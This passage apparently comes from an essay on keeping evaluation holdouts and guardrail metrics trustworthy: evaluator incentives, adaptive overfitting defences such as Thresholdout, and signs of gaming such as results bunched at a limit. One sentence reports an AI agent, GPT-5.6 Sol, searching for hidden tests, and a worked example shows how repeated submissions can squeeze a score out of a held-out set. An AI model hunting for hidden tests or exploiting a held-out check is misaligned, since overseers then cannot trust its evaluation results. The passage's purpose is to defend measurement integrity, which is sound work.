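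The second team also needs separate incentives. Manheim warns that secrecy fails if the managers who run a measure are judged by its results. If the evaluators' bonuses depend on launching the model on time, they have a reason to help the training team pass. Independence costs money and slows decisions, and outsiders may understand the work less well than the people they are checking.

The owner of an audit measure must also be able to stop others from attaching rewards to it. Britain's Year 1 phonics check began as a way to identify children at risk of reading difficulties. It soon became a way to grade teachers and schools, which gave them a reason to raise the results by any means.

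### How a held-out check wears out

Even with perfect security, a held-out check becomes less independent each time its result influences what the developer tries next. For example, suppose someone submits random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees the exact score each time. The best of 100 submissions will score about 54% by luck. They can do better by reversing every answer in the submissions that scored below half, then submitting the majority answer to each question across all 100. This scores about 60%, or about 79% with 1,000 submissions. On new questions, both methods would score about 50%.

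A developer who keeps only the changes that raise the score is unintentionally doing a weaker version of this. Standard corrections for multiple testing don't cover it, because they assume the developer chose what to test without looking at earlier results.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, a method that lets developers reuse a held-out set more times before its results become unreliable. The developer can access the held-out data only through a program. When the developer submits something to measure, such as a model's accuracy, the program compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they aren't, the developer gets the held-out average with random noise added. The person guessing at random would learn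 almost nothing, because random answers score about 50% on both sets.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but only if the number of submissions that fail to hold up there grows no faster than the square of that size. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), exploratory research can produce many bad hypotheses, which would quickly make the method unusable.

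Their other method, SparseValidate, limits the information in the answers. A hundred pass-or-fail verdicts have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, but only 5,051 if at most two are failures, so the developer learns very little about the held-out data. A practical version is to report only whether a model passed, limit the number of attempts and record each one.

In practice, a held-out set may lose reliability only slowly with repeated use. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Competitors repeatedly saw their scores on one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, a result they describe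 as somewhat surprising.

This is good evidence about ordinary reuse by people who want their models to work. But the competitors knew that a hidden set would decide the winner, so exploiting the visible one would have gained them little. The study also predates today's language models, whose training data may include a benchmark's questions. An agent can also search for hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. For developers of these models, leaks may be a bigger danger than gradual overfitting from reuse. Kaggle's arrangement is still worth copying. A developer can use one held-out check for regular decisions, save another for the final decision, and replace the first when their results diverge.

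### Signs that a guardrail is decaying

Manheim recommends setting a review date for each metric and naming events that would trigger an earlier review. Kim, Choi and colleagues propose rules that change automatically when warning signs become critical. Automatic changes stop people who benefit from the old rules from causing delays, but a false alarm would also change the rules for everyone. For most guardrails, a warning sign should lead to an investigation before any rule changes.

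Results that bunch just inside the limit are one such sign, as when patients left English emergency departments in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline. Suppose a company finds 40 experiments close to its tolerance, with 32 just inside and 8 just outside. If each side were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided in favour of passing would happen about once in 11,000 times. The company should look at the raw data for the 32 and ask how many earlier attempts each team made. Moving the limit will probably just move the bunching. If the consequences increase gradually instead, people have less to gain from landing just inside a particular limit. Results at the limit are not a warning sign for a model trained under a constraint, because its average will normally settle there without any tampering.

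Shrinking variation is harder to interpret. Everyone may have become good at the work, or the measure may have reached its ceiling, as the legal model's Confidence Theater Score did. A team can tell which by planting known failures. If the planted failures still score badly, the guardrail works. If they score as well as everything else, the team should stop relying on it and build a harder check. Results can also vary less than chance would predict. If a monthly pass rate near 95% is based on 100 cases, chance alone should make it vary by about 2 percentage points. If it has varied by only half a point all year, someone may be choosing the cases or adjusting the results.

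The guardrail's correlation with an audit measure can also weaken without gaming. Suppose the two measures have a correlation of 0.8 and independent errors. If differences in true quality between hospitals shrink by half while the errors stay the same size, the correlation will fall to 0.5. So the regulator should also check whether the guardrail's average has improved more than the audit measure's. If it has, the regulator should suspend rewards based on the guardrail and investigate the hospitals where the two measures disagree most. It should not move the rewards to the audit measure, because it would lose its only independent evidence.

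Reviewers' disagreements with the guardrail can reveal problems that other metrics miss. Each quarter, a company could have reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen cases that passed the guardrail, mixed with some that failed so that reviewers can't assume every case passed. If they reject 4 of the passing cases in one quarter and 12 in the next, the company should first give them some of the earlier cases again to check whether their standards have changed. If their standards are the same and most of the rejected cases share a trick, the company can block that trick and recheck past passing cases for it. If their standards are the same but the rejected cases have nothing in common, the guardrail has probably become a worse measure of quality in general, and the company should rely on human review until it has a replacement.
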